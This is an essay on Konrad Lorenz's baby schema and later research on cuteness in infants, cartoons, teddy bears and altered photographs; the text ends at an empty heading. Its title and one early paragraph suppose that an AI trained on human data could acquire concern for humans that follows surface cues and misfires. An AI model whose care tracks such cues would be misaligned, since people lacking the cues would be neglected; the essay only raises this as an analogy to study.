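# Baby schema: why infant-like features draw care to animals, cartoons and products, and whether AI concern for humans could follow surface cues too

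## What Lorenz proposed in 1943

Baby schema (*Kindchenschema* in German) is the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz's name for a set of infant-like features, including a large head, a domed forehead, big low-set eyes and round cheeks. He claimed that anything with these features makes people feel tenderness and an urge to care for it. Human infants have these features, as do many dolls, some lapdogs and, to a degree, the robin.

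One of Lorenz's cases was his own daughter. Before she was a year old, she saw a doll and within seconds ran to it and took it in her arms, with an expression that her father thought motherly. The historian Vicedo (2009), in *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks*, reports that he was impressed because she had never done this before, yet did it with the automatic sureness he knew from the instinctive movements of animals. A doll has a big head and round cheeks, though it needs no care.

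Lorenz proposed the baby schema in 1943 in a very long German paper, *Die angeborenen Formen möglicher Erfahrung* ("The Innate Forms of Possible Experience"). Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, put the literature since then at more than a hundred scientific articles. Researchers have altered photographs of infants to strengthen or weaken the features, measured the brain activity of people looking at them, and tested for the same effect with pets, cars and robots. More recently, the idea has been used as an analogy for artificial intelligence. If human tenderness reacts to surface features that infants share with dolls, then an AI trained on human data might acquire a concern that reacts to surface signs of a human being. That concern could misfire when the signs appear without a human, or a human appears without the signs. How well the analogy holds depends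 partly on what Lorenz claimed, which differs in several places from the version now in circulation.

### Cues, targets and releasing mechanisms

Lorenz (1903–1989) and the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the comparative and evolutionary study of animal behaviour. Much of their early work concerned the difference between a response's *cue*, the perceptible feature that triggers it, and its *target*, the thing it evolved to serve.

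Lorenz's tame jackdaws show the gap between what a response is for and what triggers it. When a predator seizes a jackdaw, its companions make a rattling call and attack together. Lorenz (1978), in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, his late textbook of ethology, describes how he discovered the trigger when he pulled a pair of wet black swimming trunks out of his pocket in front of the birds. Anything black and limp would do, so long as it dangled or fluttered and a living creature was carrying it. Even a jackdaw with a black feather in its beak provoked the full reaction. A rigid black object had no effect, so Lorenz could wave his camera about, but he had to hide when he changed the film because the film pack had black paper tabs. In a jackdaw's ordinary life, something black and floppy in another animal's grip is presumably a companion in trouble often enough that the birds lose little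 by reacting to the cue.

Lorenz's explanation was the *innate releasing mechanism*, an inborn filter that sets off a particular behaviour when certain cues appear. He compared it to a lock that only one shape of key will open. According to *The early theoretical development of Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004), the concept first appears explicitly in a 1935 paper on the social life of birds. Lorenz called a behaviour innate if an animal performed it without previous training. For example, a mother bird treats her first chicks correctly even though she has had no earlier ones to practise on.

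Lorenz also argued that care in birds consists of separate responses, each with its own trigger. Vicedo retells his observation of a Muscovy duck that "rescued" a mallard duckling from the experimenter's hands, then bit and killed it minutes later when it tried to mix with her own brood. The duckling's situation had triggered first a rescue response and then an attack, but an observer who saw only the rescue would have credited the duck with concern for the duckling.

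Reacting to a few cues takes little effort, but it leaves an animal open to error. Brooding geese will roll a smooth pebble or a discarded cigarette packet into the nest as if it were an egg. When the cue is relative, such as being larger or having more contrast, and has no upper limit, an animal can respond more strongly to a dummy than to the real object. Tinbergen, working with gulls, and the ethologist Gerard Baerends, working with oystercatchers, gave brooding birds a choice between their own eggs and dummies that were too large and too boldly coloured. The birds preferred the dummies and, once settled on them, no longer sat on their own eggs, which defeated the purpose of brooding. Baerends filmed one oystercatcher trying to brood a painted egg too big for it to stand astride.

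Ethologists call such a dummy a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. Lorenz described the mechanism in these cases as open on one side: the birds favour an egg as big as possible, with no upper limit, and nothing in their past had exposed them to one the size of a melon. Cuckoos exploit the same weakness. Lorenz's teacher Oskar Heinroth called feeding a young cuckoo a kind of vice among birds. When he put a fledged cuckoo into an aviary with other insect-eating birds, many of them fed it, including birds hatched that same year that were too young to breed.

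Lorenz held that people have several mechanisms of this open-sided sort. The one for looking after infants was his main example.

### The seven features

The 1943 paper lists what an object must have in order to look, in Lorenz's German, *niedlich*, *süß* or *herzig*, words that English covers roughly with "cute" and "sweet". In the translation that Kawaguchi and Waller provide, the list comes to this:

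1. a head that is large and thick in relation to the body;
2. a braincase that dominates the face, with a domed, protruding forehead;
3. large eyes, set low, below the middle of the skull;
4. short, thick limbs with big hands and feet;
5. rounded body shapes in general;
6. a soft and springy surface, like the fat layer of a healthy child;
7. round, protruding cheeks, without which, Lorenz thought, a child's head would lose much of its charm.

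Lorenz later added clumsy movement to the schema. In the 1978 textbook, he illustrates it with a toddler who has just learned to walk and cannot keep a straight line toward what it wants, and a dachshund puppy that stays on course when walking or trotting but veers off as soon as it tries to gallop.

Lorenz's list does not include a small nose or mouth, although the lovable heads in his drawing do have smaller muzzles and beaks. Psychology papers usually list both, along with a large head, big eyes, chubby cheeks and a high forehead. Attributing the small nose and mouth to Lorenz is a very common mistake. Kawaguchi, Nakamura and Tomonaga (2021) made it in *Evolution of baby schema recognition from the comparative-cognitive perspective*, crediting a "smaller nose and mouth" to him three years before Kawaguchi's own review with Waller pointed out that he had not mentioned them. The mistake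 matters a little because later experiments usually shrink both features when altering faces, so they test a slightly different list from Lorenz's.

The larger loss is that later studies seldom mention limbs, body shape, the feel of the skin or movement, which make up half of the eight items if one counts the later addition. A photograph of a face can show the forehead, eyes and cheeks, but not how large the head is relative to the body or how the skin feels.

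### How the features add up

Lorenz added to the first item that the best ratio of head to body could perhaps be found by experiment, as with Tinbergen's blackbirds. He modeled his whole claim about how the features combine on those experiments.

Nestling blackbirds gape for food and point their open beaks at the parent's head. To find out what they treat as a head, Tinbergen replaced the parent with pairs of sticks or cardboard discs that differed in only one way. The nestlings gaped at the slightly nearer of two sticks, the higher of two touching discs, and the smaller of two discs.

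Tinbergen then tested the cues against each other. He took a large disc with a smaller one at its edge and turned it so that the smaller disc moved down around the rim. The nestlings kept gaping at the small disc for part of the way, then switched to the top edge of the whole dummy, so height eventually overrode size. In unpublished work, Ilse Prechtl made the small disc, or "head", nearer as well as smaller, and the nestlings followed it much further down. Adding a conspicuous structure in the middle of the disc could strengthen the effect further.

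In *summation of cues*, each cue contributes its own amount to the response, independently of the others. Removing one cue weakens the response but need not eliminate it, and a strong dose of one can make up for the absence of another. Lorenz concluded that a nestling has a handful of separate reactions whose effects add together, rather than an inborn picture of a parent, however simplified. The word "schema" suggests a picture, and in 1978 he granted that it was understandable that people had chosen the word at first.

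Applied to people, summation means that each infant-like feature adds to the response, so something can draw care without looking like a baby overall. A creature with a round forehead and large eyes but long thin legs should get part of the effect, and a doll with a larger head and plumper cheeks than any real infant should get more than an infant does. Lorenz applied the same rule to young animals, writing that they are cute only "in proportion to the number and effectiveness of the characteristics mentioned".

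In 1943, nobody had done an experiment on people comparable to the disc experiment with nestling blackbirds. In 1978 Lorenz wrote that the human response demonstrably follows the summation rule, but he named no experiment on people in that passage. He instead pointed out that German names for animals that evoke the response often end in the diminutive *-chen*, as in *Rotkehlchen*, the robin. Kawaguchi and Waller cite later studies in which eye size alone had little to do with how cute a face looked, and the impression of the whole face mattered beyond the sum of its parts. These findings suggest that people respond less like nestling blackbirds than Lorenz supposed.

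### What the drawing shows

The drawing that went with the list is now more familiar than the list. It shows eight heads in profile. The left column has a child, a jerboa (a small desert rodent that hops on its hind legs), a Pekingese dog and a robin. The right column has a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole.

Only the top pair in Lorenz's figure compares young with old. In the other pairs, he put an adult animal that people coo over beside an adult of a roughly similar kind that they don't. The jerboa, for example, is fully grown and is paired with a hare. According to the caption, which Lorenz repeated in substance in his textbook, the left column shows head proportions that people find lovable, and the right column shows relatives that do not release the drive to give care. "Relatives" is loose in places, since a jerboa is a rodent and a hare is not. Most people who see the figure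 take all of it for a comparison of young with old, and Vicedo, who worked from the German original, also describes it as infants on the left and adults on the right.

Lorenz used the drawing to claim that an adult robin, which doesn't need care, triggers a response meant for human children because of the shape of its head. This is a bolder claim than the unsurprising one people read into the drawing, that baby animals look like babies.

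The drawing is weak evidence because Lorenz chose the animals, and he could have picked a cute one with a long face. In every pair, the creature on the left is also the smaller one in real life, so even readers who agree about which column is more lovable cannot tell from the drawing whether head proportions or small size is responsible.

### What Lorenz had to go on

According to Kawaguchi and Waller, Lorenz based his argument on visual inspection, without quantitative or systematic observation. Vicedo notes that he had done no research on human behaviour. His evidence came from his daughter and the doll, his pets, and his own feelings when he looked at them.

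Certain objects give people the feeling that *herzig* names, along with an impulse to pick the object up. Lorenz took the special quality of this feeling as a sign of an underlying instinct. After the war he turned this into a general principle, borrowed from the psychologist William McDougall, that people have as many instincts as they have distinguishable emotions. By 1950 he was writing that the pleasure of fondling a plump baby meant the existence of a releasing mechanism was "clearly proven". He added that a normal man, and even more a woman, would find it very hard to abandon a puppy after petting it.

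The puppy is weak evidence because someone who has just spent time petting an animal may be responding to warmth, contact and a little shared history as well as the shape of its forehead. The daughter's reaction is better evidence, because it came within seconds and was to something lifeless. But Lorenz's test for innateness considers only whether the child had performed the act before. Adults have picked up and held an eleven-month-old girl every day of her life, and the doll was made to look like something one holds. Imitation therefore explains her running to it about as well as an inborn mechanism does.

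Lorenz's closest thing to data came from dolls. He observed that manufacturers had discovered on their own that exaggerated infant proportions sell, and he considered the American Kewpie doll a supernormal stimulus for humans, comparable to the giant egg. In northern Germany he had heard people praise a pretty infant by saying it looked like a Käthe Kruse doll, using the doll as the standard for the child. Sales are a kind of uncontrolled choice test, so nobody can tell from them alone whether buyers were paying for the cheeks, the clothes or the novelty. Researchers began to measure toys and cartoon figures only decades later.

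If people do react to these features, infants may have evolved them to draw care, or adults may have evolved a sensitivity to features that infants had anyway. Lorenz tended to choose between these explanations too quickly. In ethology, the first case is a *releaser* in the strict sense, a signal shaped by the response to it, like the bright patterns in the open beaks of nestlings. Lorenz thought the fat pads in a baby's cheeks were such a signal. He rejected the rival explanation, that they help with sucking, because the monkeys most closely related to us lack such pads and presumably suck perfectly well. That's a decent argument for cheeks, but for eyes and foreheads, evolved adult sensitivity looks like at least as good an explanation. Kawaguchi and Waller note that the eyes and brain develop earlier than the rest of the face, so a young head would have a large forehead and large eyes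 whether or not adults responded to them. They regard the matter as unsettled.

Lorenz was more cautious than his followers on two points. He did not claim that other animals have a baby schema. He wrote that such responses come with a specific inner experience in humans "and probably also in animals", though nobody can be certain about animals. Almost no one has since tested whether animals react to these facial proportions in their own young. He also gave no figures for any of the features, and his remark about Tinbergen's blackbirds suggests he knew someone would have to determine them.

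Lorenz drew an absolute line between inborn and learned behaviour and held that neither could turn into the other, either in an individual's life or in evolution. Brigandt points out that nobody before him had taken so strict a view. Psychologists attacked it after the war, most prominently Daniel Lehrman in 1953, and many ethologists came to treat innate and learned as the ends of a continuum, but Lorenz never gave up the division. Whether people respond to the baby schema is a separate question from whether the response is innate. People may well feel tender toward round-cheeked, big-eyed things, but the tendency could be present at birth or develop through years of contact with infants, dolls and other people's reactions to them. The studies of children that Kawaguchi and Waller review do not settle which it is.

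### The setting of the paper

Lorenz wrote the paper as a military psychologist in occupied Poland. It is a treatise of about 170 pages on the innate basis of human experience, taste and morals, and only a few pages discuss infants. Another theme is decline. Lorenz believed that civilised people were degenerating as he thought domestic animals do, through the loss and coarsening of their instincts. In 1943 he called this *Verhausschweinung*, roughly "turning into domestic pigs" (quoted by the historian Kaufmann, 2018, in *Konrad Lorenz*).

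Lorenz supported the Nazi regime, and in articles of the late 1930s and early 1940s he called for the *Ausmerzung* (eradication) of people he considered defective or ethically inferior. The wider public learned of these texts only around 1973, when he received the Nobel Prize. According to Kaufmann, he believed until his death that civilised humanity was decaying genetically.

This background matters for how to read the confidence of the 1943 text, though whether a domed forehead makes people want to pick something up is a question for measurement. Lorenz explained decline as fixed, inborn, species-wide responses going wrong, so his account depended on humans having such responses. He asserted a number of them on no better evidence than he had for the baby schema.

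### Two uses of one term

Later researchers took over the name and used it for two different things, a confusion that Kawaguchi and Waller did most to sort out.

In the *categorical* use, "baby schema" means infants as opposed to adults. An experimenter shows people photographs of babies and adults, finds that they look sooner or longer at the babies, and reports an effect of baby schema. In the *graded* use, which Kawaguchi and Waller call "spectrum", the term means the degree to which a face or object has infant-like features. Here an experimenter might edit one infant's photograph to make a version with a higher forehead and larger eyes and another with a lower forehead and smaller eyes, then compare how people respond. A round-faced, large-eyed adult has a lot of baby schema in the graded use but none in the categorical use, while the reverse is true of a thin-faced infant.

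The two kinds of study support different conclusions. A categorical result shows that infants get a special response but not which cue produces it, because babies differ from adults in skin, hair, teeth, expression and much else. Viewers may even be responding to the knowledge that they are looking at a baby, which is not a cue in Lorenz's sense. A graded result can link the response to particular features, because everything else about the face stays the same. By itself, it cannot show that real infants have those features to that extent, or that the features explain why people respond to infants as they do. Lorenz's own position was graded, since neither his drawing nor his remark that young animals are cute only in proportion to the features they have would make sense otherwise.

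The two uses reflect a difference in what the observer perceives. In 1983 the psychologists Katherine Hildebrandt and Hiram Fitzgerald suggested that people respond to infants in two steps. The general look of an infant, its *babyishness*, produces a positive reaction, and the attractiveness of the individual infant, its *cuteness*, determines how strong the reaction is. Babyishness is how young something looks, while cuteness is the appeal that an observer feels or reports. They often rise together, but a newborn is as young as a baby can be and isn't necessarily as cute as a baby can be. Asking people how old something looks therefore doesn't measure how much they like it.

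Researchers define the response just as loosely. Kawaguchi and Waller complain that papers use "baby schema effects" to mean a rating of cuteness, a preference for one picture over another, or a change in some bodily measure, and they recommend that authors specify which. Lorenz meant the drive to give care. He assumed that the sweet feeling and the urge to look after the thing arrive together, as they seemed to when his daughter picked up the doll, so he never asked whether someone could find a thing adorable without wanting to look after it.

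## First measurements, Mickey Mouse and the teddy bear, 1960s to 1995

The psychologists who began testing Lorenz's idea in the 1960s mostly measured which of several drawings or photographs people called cute, attractive or babyish, rather than the urge to give care. Their results also bear on how pronounced a feature should be to work best.

Suppose an experimenter draws a series of infant faces, each with a higher forehead than the last. If people like each face more than the one before, their response has no upper limit, as Lorenz thought. Their liking may instead rise and then fall. If it peaks at a forehead higher than any real baby's, exaggeration can produce a supernormal infant, one that people like more than any living baby, but only up to a point. If it peaks at an ordinary baby's forehead, exaggeration doesn't make the face more appealing.

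### Drawings of faces

The early experimenters liked line drawings because they could move one feature and leave the rest alone. *Adult Responses to Infant Cuteness*, a master's thesis by Hildebrandt (1976), reviewed several of these experiments. In 1960 Brooks and Hochberg varied the height of the eyes and found that people thought a face cutest when the eyes sat slightly above its centre. This differed from Lorenz's account, which put the eyes below the middle of the skull.

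Gardner and Wallach (1965) used heads in profile, as Lorenz had in his drawing. They exaggerated the proportions of real infants to produce a profile more babyish than a baby's. Of the early experiments, this is the closest to the oystercatcher's giant egg, because the exaggeration goes beyond real infants. But the experiment tested which shapes people identify as a baby's head. A caricature of a politician can be easier to recognise than a photograph without being better liked, and the same may be true of a caricature of a baby.

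In 1977, Sternglanz, Gray and Murakami published a study of what makes an infant's face appealing. They showed college students drawings of an infant's face that varied in eye height, eye width, both together, iris size, or the position of all the features on the face. The Geophysical Institute's *Time and the Teddy Bear* appears to describe the same experiment, and says the students used an eight-step scale from unattractive to cute. For each feature, students generally rated one version well above the others. The experimenters combined the top-rated versions into a face with a high forehead and large eyes, and concluded that Lorenz was right. Men gave all the drawings higher ratings than women did, but both sexes favoured the same versions, and experience with children made no difference.

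Their results fit an optimal forehead size better than they fit Lorenz's open-sided mechanism, in which more exaggerated features would keep increasing the appeal. Students liked a face most when its features were at a medium height, less when they were at their lowest and the forehead was largest, and least when they sat high and left little forehead. Ratings of drawings alone can't show whether real babies have the proportions students preferred. That would also require measurements of babies.

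Some later writers have treated the supernormal effect of exaggerated infant features as established. In a paper on facial beauty, Cunningham (1986) cited this experiment and work by the psychologist Thomas Alley for the claim that people respond more positively to infant features, even supernormal ones, than to the features of older people. This comparison doesn't test for a supernormal effect, which would require people to respond more positively to an exaggerated infant than to an ordinary one.

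### Photographs of real infants

Hildebrandt wanted to know whether the results from drawings would hold for real babies. She photographed infants of four and eight months with roughly neutral expressions and chose eleven of each age. She then showed 43 students thirty pairs of photographs each and had them pick the cuter one in each pair. Two experimenters recorded eleven characteristics of every baby, including the width of its eyes and whether it was drooling.

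Almost none of the measurements predicted cuteness. Of the 22 correlations, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Among the four-month-olds, babies whose eyes were closer together ranked as cuter. Among the eight-month-olds the relation was reversed, and Hildebrandt dismissed it as probably an accident. Babies with taller eyes tended to rank as cuter in the younger group, but the correlation of .49 was not significant with only eleven faces. Eye height had no relation to cuteness in the older group. Babies with larger irises ranked as slightly less cute in both groups.

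Hildebrandt and Hiram Fitzgerald later measured fourteen features in photographs of infants of various ages, and this time found a pattern. According to Cunningham's summary, people gave higher ratings to infants with taller and wider eyes, higher foreheads and larger cheeks, and lower ratings to those with wide noses, tall ears or tall mouths. This is close to Lorenz's list with the nose and mouth added. Even so, Kawaguchi and Waller draw on this study, among others, for their point that eye size alone is a weak cue.

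Eye size has a strong effect in drawings but a weak one in photographs, partly because babies of the same age don't differ much. In Hildebrandt's thesis, with each face enlarged to a height of 192 millimetres, the eyes of the four-month-olds ranged from 10 to 13.5 millimetres tall. The two measurers sometimes disagreed by as much as 3 millimetres on a measurement. An illustrator can double the size of an eye, but the differences among real infants are so small that measurement error can hide them.

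In real babies, how tall an eye looks also depends on how wide the baby has opened it, and so partly on expression. When Hildebrandt asked her raters what had mattered most, they named facial expression and eyes 32 times each, followed by hair (22) and fatness (19). Only nine answers mentioned facial proportions. Large eyes may make a plump, cheerful baby more appealing but do little for a thin, worried one, and a correlation based on eye size alone will average the two effects.

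The correlation would be even weaker if people find medium eyes cuter than small or huge ones, because cuteness would then rise and fall as eyes get bigger. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be near zero even when eye size matters a good deal.

The raters disagreed with one another as well. In Hildebrandt's main experiment, forty students each ranked six photographs of babies by cuteness, and the twenty who saw four-month-olds produced eighteen different rankings. She therefore compared each student's behaviour with that student's own ranking. Students could look at each photograph for as long as they liked, and they looked longer at the babies they later ranked as cuter. They did not reliably smile more at those babies, as measured by electrodes over the cheek muscle, and the sweat response in their palms did not differ either. Hildebrandt had told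 them to keep their faces neutral, which may have suppressed their smiles. Longer looking shows interest, and perhaps liking, but not necessarily a desire to pick the baby up.

### When the preference appears

Fullard and Reiling (1976) studied the age at which people begin to prefer infants to adults. They compared preferences for pictures of young and adult humans and animals, so their study was categorical in the sense of the last section. Girls began to prefer infants at about thirteen or fourteen, and boys about two years later. This timing suggested a link with puberty, and so with readiness to be a parent.

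Experience is an equally good explanation. Hildebrandt describes a 1953 study by Cann in which men and women chose between pictures of an adult and a baby of the same species. Women chose the baby more often than men did, whether or not they had children, but fathers and men whose wives were pregnant chose it more often than other men. Thirteen-year-old girls are also more likely than boys to look after small children. Kawaguchi and Waller cite another study in which children aged seven to ten already preferred infants, so the age at which the preference appears is uncertain.

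### Head shape and protection

Alley took a different approach to the problem of features that vary together. He changed the shape of the whole head with a *cardioidal transformation*, a formula that imitates how a skull changes from infancy to adulthood. In its simplest form, the formula moves a point on the head's outline, at distance *r* from a centre and angle *θ* from the vertical, to a new distance of *r*(1 − *k* cos *θ*). A positive *k* draws the crown in and moves the jaw out, which makes the head look older, and a negative *k* does the reverse. The experimenter can therefore change the forehead and chin together with one number, without having to guess which feature matters.

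In 1981 Alley had 25 undergraduates, 18 of them women, rate the cuteness of line drawings that differed only in head shape. They rated the more infant-like heads cuter. Two years later he studied protection and care, varying head shape in one paper and body shape and size in another. Adults reported a stronger inclination to protect or care for the more infant-like figures.

Of the early experiments, Alley's come closest to testing what Lorenz claimed, because Alley asked about a motive to give care. But they recorded only what people said about outline drawings, not whether anyone gave care. And because the formula imitates growth, people may infer that a younger-looking head belongs to a younger child, who does need more protection. An adult who reasoned this way would give the same answers without an inborn releasing mechanism.

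Two studies linked real children's appearance to how adults treated them. In 1984 McCabe reported that physically abused children had facial proportions that looked older than those of other children of the same age. Adults may be less protective of a child who looks older, or may expect more of the child and punish them for falling short. Langlois and colleagues found in 1995 that mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive infants tended toward routine care. Appearance may therefore have affected a mother's warmth more than whether she looked after the baby at all. Both findings are correlations, and "attractive" in the second study covers more than baby schema.

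### Mickey Mouse

Other researchers looked for the effect in things people buy and watch. For his 1979 essay *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used dial calipers to measure three versions of Mickey: the thin-nosed figure of the early 1930s, the Mickey of a 1947 cartoon, and the modern one. All three ratios he calculated rose steadily.

| Ratio | Early 1930s | Late 1970s |
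|---|---|---|
| Height of eye to length of head | 27% | 42% |
| Length of head to length of body | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Nose to front ear, against nose to rear ear | 71.7% | 95.6% |

The last ratio is a proxy for a bulging forehead. Disney's artists always drew Mickey's head as a circle, so they couldn't raise his brow directly. Instead, they moved his ears back, which left more of his rounded head in front of them. They also lowered his trouser line to make his legs look shorter and pudgier. On each ratio Mickey had moved closer to his young nephew Morty, although his head was still smaller relative to his body than Morty's.

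Mickey's character had changed too. In *Steamboat Willie* (1928), he squeezes and pummels farm animals to make music out of their cries. As he became a national symbol, people wrote to the studio whenever he misbehaved, and Disney gradually made him blander. Gould thought the artists had applied Lorenz's principle without knowing it, and he found more adult proportions in Mickey's enemies. Mortimer, a rival for Minnie in a 1936 cartoon, has a head 29 percent as long as his body, compared with 45 percent for Mickey, and his snout takes up 80 percent of his head.

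Gould's evidence consists of only three drawings of one character, and he admitted that he was partly having fun. Mickey's eyes grew partly because artists changed how they drew them, turning the black dot that had been his whole eye into the pupil of a larger one. Goofy fits the theory poorly, because audiences love him even though he has the small head and long snout of a villain.

Another, more mundane explanation for Mickey's new face is that illustrators use body proportions to show a character's age. In *Body proportions as information for age and cuteness*, Pittenger (1990) measured 100 pairs of animals in children's picture books. In 93 pairs, the animal meant to be older had the smaller head relative to its body. Disney's artists may have made Mickey look younger to show that he had become more innocent, because viewers associate youth with innocence. If so, the change was a storytelling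 choice, whether or not it made anyone in the audience want to look after him.

### The teddy bear

A teddy bear has no storyline, so its face doesn't have to change to fit a change in character. Hinde and Barden (1985), in *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, measured bears from an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. The oldest, from 1903, had a low forehead and a long snout, and wore a muzzle. Later bears had higher foreheads, with a rank correlation of .52 between date and relative forehead height, where 1 would mean that every newer bear had a higher forehead than every older one. Snouts got shorter, with a stronger correlation of −.74, but had stopped shortening by the 1930s.

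Hinde and Barden's explanation works even if nobody involved knows about baby schema. A shop sells bears that differ slightly from one another, and customers buy the ones that appeal to them, often without being able to say why. The maker then produces more of what sold, with small variations, and the process repeats the next year. After eighty years, the bears will have drifted toward whatever buyers respond to, much as a dog breed can drift when owners keep choosing the puppies they like best. The toys don't need to reproduce for this to happen, as long as sales determine which designs get copied.

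Hinde and Barden saw two complications. Toy makers know what sells, so their new designs, unlike mutations in nature, are likely to lean towards the favoured features already. Fashion can also reinforce itself, since people who grew up with one kind of bear may come to think that a bear should look like that. They also found an exception, a Pooh bear on sale in 1984 with a very small braincase, from a line that went back to the 1920s and, they remarked, "has always been known for its lack of intelligence". Pooh's lasting popularity shows that a well-loved story can make up for a low forehead.

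Forty years later Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025), in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, ran a much larger test. By their count Hinde and Barden had used 15 bears. They collected pictures of 250, made by eight manufacturers between the 1900s and the 1980s, and published their predictions beforehand. Foreheads did rise. The eyes moved from above the middle of the face, on average, to below it. But the eyes didn't get bigger relative to the head, and the heads didn't get rounder. Even for foreheads the correlation with date was only .25. (They give the older figure as .59, though Hinde and Barden reported .52; .59 is the forehead ratio of the Pooh bear.)

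Borredon and colleagues suggest that the museum's bears exaggerated the trend, because recent bears are far more plentiful than old ones and a curator can pick the prettiest. Their own sample has a similar weakness, since they could only measure bears that somebody had kept, photographed or put up for sale.

To explain why some features stayed the same, they propose that nobody would want cuteness to increase forever, and that head shape may have reached its "sweet spot" early on. The snouts Hinde and Barden measured, which stopped shrinking in the 1930s, would fit that idea, as would the medium-height features that Sternglanz's students preferred. But the idea can explain any result, because any change can be attributed to buyers' choices and any lack of change to a feature having already reached its best value. Testing it would require finding the best-liked value independently, by asking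 people to choose among bears with smaller and larger eyes, and then checking whether real designs had stopped there.

The histories of Mickey and the teddy bear don't show what caused the changes. Hinde and Barden argued that two unrelated "species" changing in the same way made Lorenz's explanation more plausible. This is fair, but researchers noticed these two because they had changed in an interesting direction. Early teddy bears resembled real bears, so almost any move toward a softer, simpler toy would have shortened the snout. Borredon and colleagues add that some early bears may have been collectibles for adults, so a change of purpose could explain the different face. Sales measure what people want to own, but they don't show that the toy makes people feel protective.

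### Who was choosing the bears

Adults buy most teddy bears, but children receive them. In *The survival of the cutest*, Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995) pointed out that this makes the evolutionary story odd, because it is unclear why a small child, who needs looking after, would prefer a toy that seems to need the same. They tested children aged four, six and eight with baby-featured and adult-featured bears. Only the six- and eight-year-olds preferred the baby-featured ones.

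They concluded that the youngest children had not driven the bear's evolution, and that the preference may be part of nurturant feelings toward the young that develop fairly late. Parents and other adults are therefore the likely drivers, though older children who asked for a particular bear could have contributed. The experiment shows that four-year-olds lacked the preference, but the claim about buyers is inferred from ruling out the youngest children.

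Age six is still much younger than the thirteen or fourteen that Fullard and Reiling found. The two uses of "baby schema" may explain some of the gap. A child may choose an adult over an infant because adults look after her, and still prefer the rounder of two bears. The bears differ in their features, and who can take care of whom doesn't affect that choice.

A recent study of teddy bears suggests that faces may matter less than this literature assumes. More than 11,000 people judged 436 photographs of bears. They chose between bears on several grounds, including, according to PsyPost's *What teddy bears reveal about comfort and care*, which one they would want to protect if it were threatened. The University of Montpellier's *What Your Teddy Bear Reveals About You and Your Relationship with Nature* reports that cuteness went together with beauty, comfort and the wish to protect. For adults,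 comfort counted most. Buyers who squeeze a bear before paying for it are selecting for softness, the sixth item on Lorenz's list, which forehead measurements do not capture.

### Adults with baby faces

Some adults keep infant-like features too. *Do Babyfaced Adults Receive More Help?* lists large eyes, a protruding forehead, a small chin, full lips and thin, arched brows as signs of youth. After puberty the eyebrows thicken, the eyes look smaller and the lips thin, but these changes are greater in some people than in others.

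People attribute childlike traits to babyfaced adults, judging them to be warmer, more trusting, more submissive, weaker and more naive than adults with mature faces. In 1986 Berry and McArthur reviewed this *babyface effect* and explained it as an overextension of a useful response. People are so ready to recognise that a baby is helpless and harmless that they form the same impression of adults who merely resemble babies.

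The effect matters here because it shows that a cue can keep influencing people after they have correctly identified the thing that carries it. A person who sees a photograph of a round-faced man of forty knows that he is not a baby but still judges him a little as if he were one. In this case, though, the cue changes a judgment of character, and that may not help him. An employer who finds him gentle and honest may also think him too innocent to be put in charge.

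## Altered infant faces and brain imaging, 2007 to 2018

Early experimenters could alter drawings of babies but had to use photographs as they were. Image-editing software later let researchers change only a baby's proportions in a photograph, and brain scanners let them measure brain activity as well as ratings.

### Altering a photograph

The standard method comes from *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception* (2009), by Glocker, Langleben and colleagues. They took 40 photographs from the set Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald used in 1979, all of infants aged 7 to 13 months with neutral expressions. They straightened each face and scaled it so that the head measured 500 pixels from crown to chin. Then they marked points such as the corners of the eyes and the widest part of the nose, and measured the distances between them.

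They measured the width of the face in pixels and calculated five ratios that describe the size of the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth. They used eye width rather than eye height because height depends on how far a baby has opened its eyes. They counted everything above the line between the inner corners of the eyes as forehead, and compared it with everything below. In the average baby the upper part was 130.8 percent as long as the lower part, which puts the eyes about 57 percent of the way down the head, below the middle, as Lorenz had said.

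The researchers scored each feature by how many standard deviations it lay from the average of the 40 babies. A standard deviation measures how much babies typically differ from the average. A wide face, high forehead, wide eyes, short nose, narrow nose and narrow mouth all count as high baby schema. A face's total is the mean of its six scores, with the signs for the nose and mouth reversed so that smaller counts as higher.

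The table works through one face. The averages and standard deviations are the real ones, but the baby is invented.

| Measure | Average (standard deviation) | Invented baby | Its score | High version | Low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face width, pixels | 317.4 (14.0) | 324.4 | +0.5 | 331.4 | 303.4 |
| Forehead, % of lower face | 130.8 (10.8) | 120.0 | −1.0 | 141.6 | 120.0 |
| Eye width, % of face width | 18.5 (0.9) | 19.4 | +1.0 | 19.4 | 17.6 |
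| Nose length, % of head length | 14.8 (0.9) | 15.7 | −1.0 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Nose width, % of face width | 24.3 (1.6) | 23.5 | +0.5 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Mouth width, % of face width | 28.4 (2.1) | 30.5 | −1.0 | 26.3 | 30.5 |
| Total | 0 | | −0.17 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

This baby's nose is 0.9 points longer than average, which is one standard deviation, so it scores −1.0 for nose length. Its large eyes and wide face nearly offset its long nose, low forehead and wide mouth, so its total is close to average. To make the high version, an editor moves the eyes down by about 20 pixels, widens the face by 7, shortens the nose by 9, and narrows the nose and mouth. The eyes are already wide enough for the face, so the editor widens them only in proportion to it. The low version keeps the baby's own forehead, nose length and mouth, and changes the other three features.

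Glocker and colleagues did this with photographs of 17 babies, which gave them 51 pictures. They changed the forehead first, rescaled the head to 500 pixels, and then altered the face width, eyes, nose and mouth. They then measured the faces again and matched the skin colour to the original. The average total was 1.0 for the high baby schema versions and −1.1 for the low ones.

The researchers kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces would still look normal. No single feature was therefore as exaggerated as the oystercatcher's giant egg, but the combination could be extreme. The totals of the 17 unaltered babies had a standard deviation of only 0.3, so a total of 1.0 is more than three standard deviations above a typical baby. Hardly any real baby would have all six features at that level.

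That small spread also suggests that the features don't tend to occur together. If the six varied independently, the totals should have a standard deviation of about 0.4, and it would be larger if babies with big eyes also tended to have small noses. Seventeen faces are too few to settle this, but they show no sign that, among babies of similar age, a single underlying quantity makes one baby higher in baby schema than another.

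### What people said about the faces

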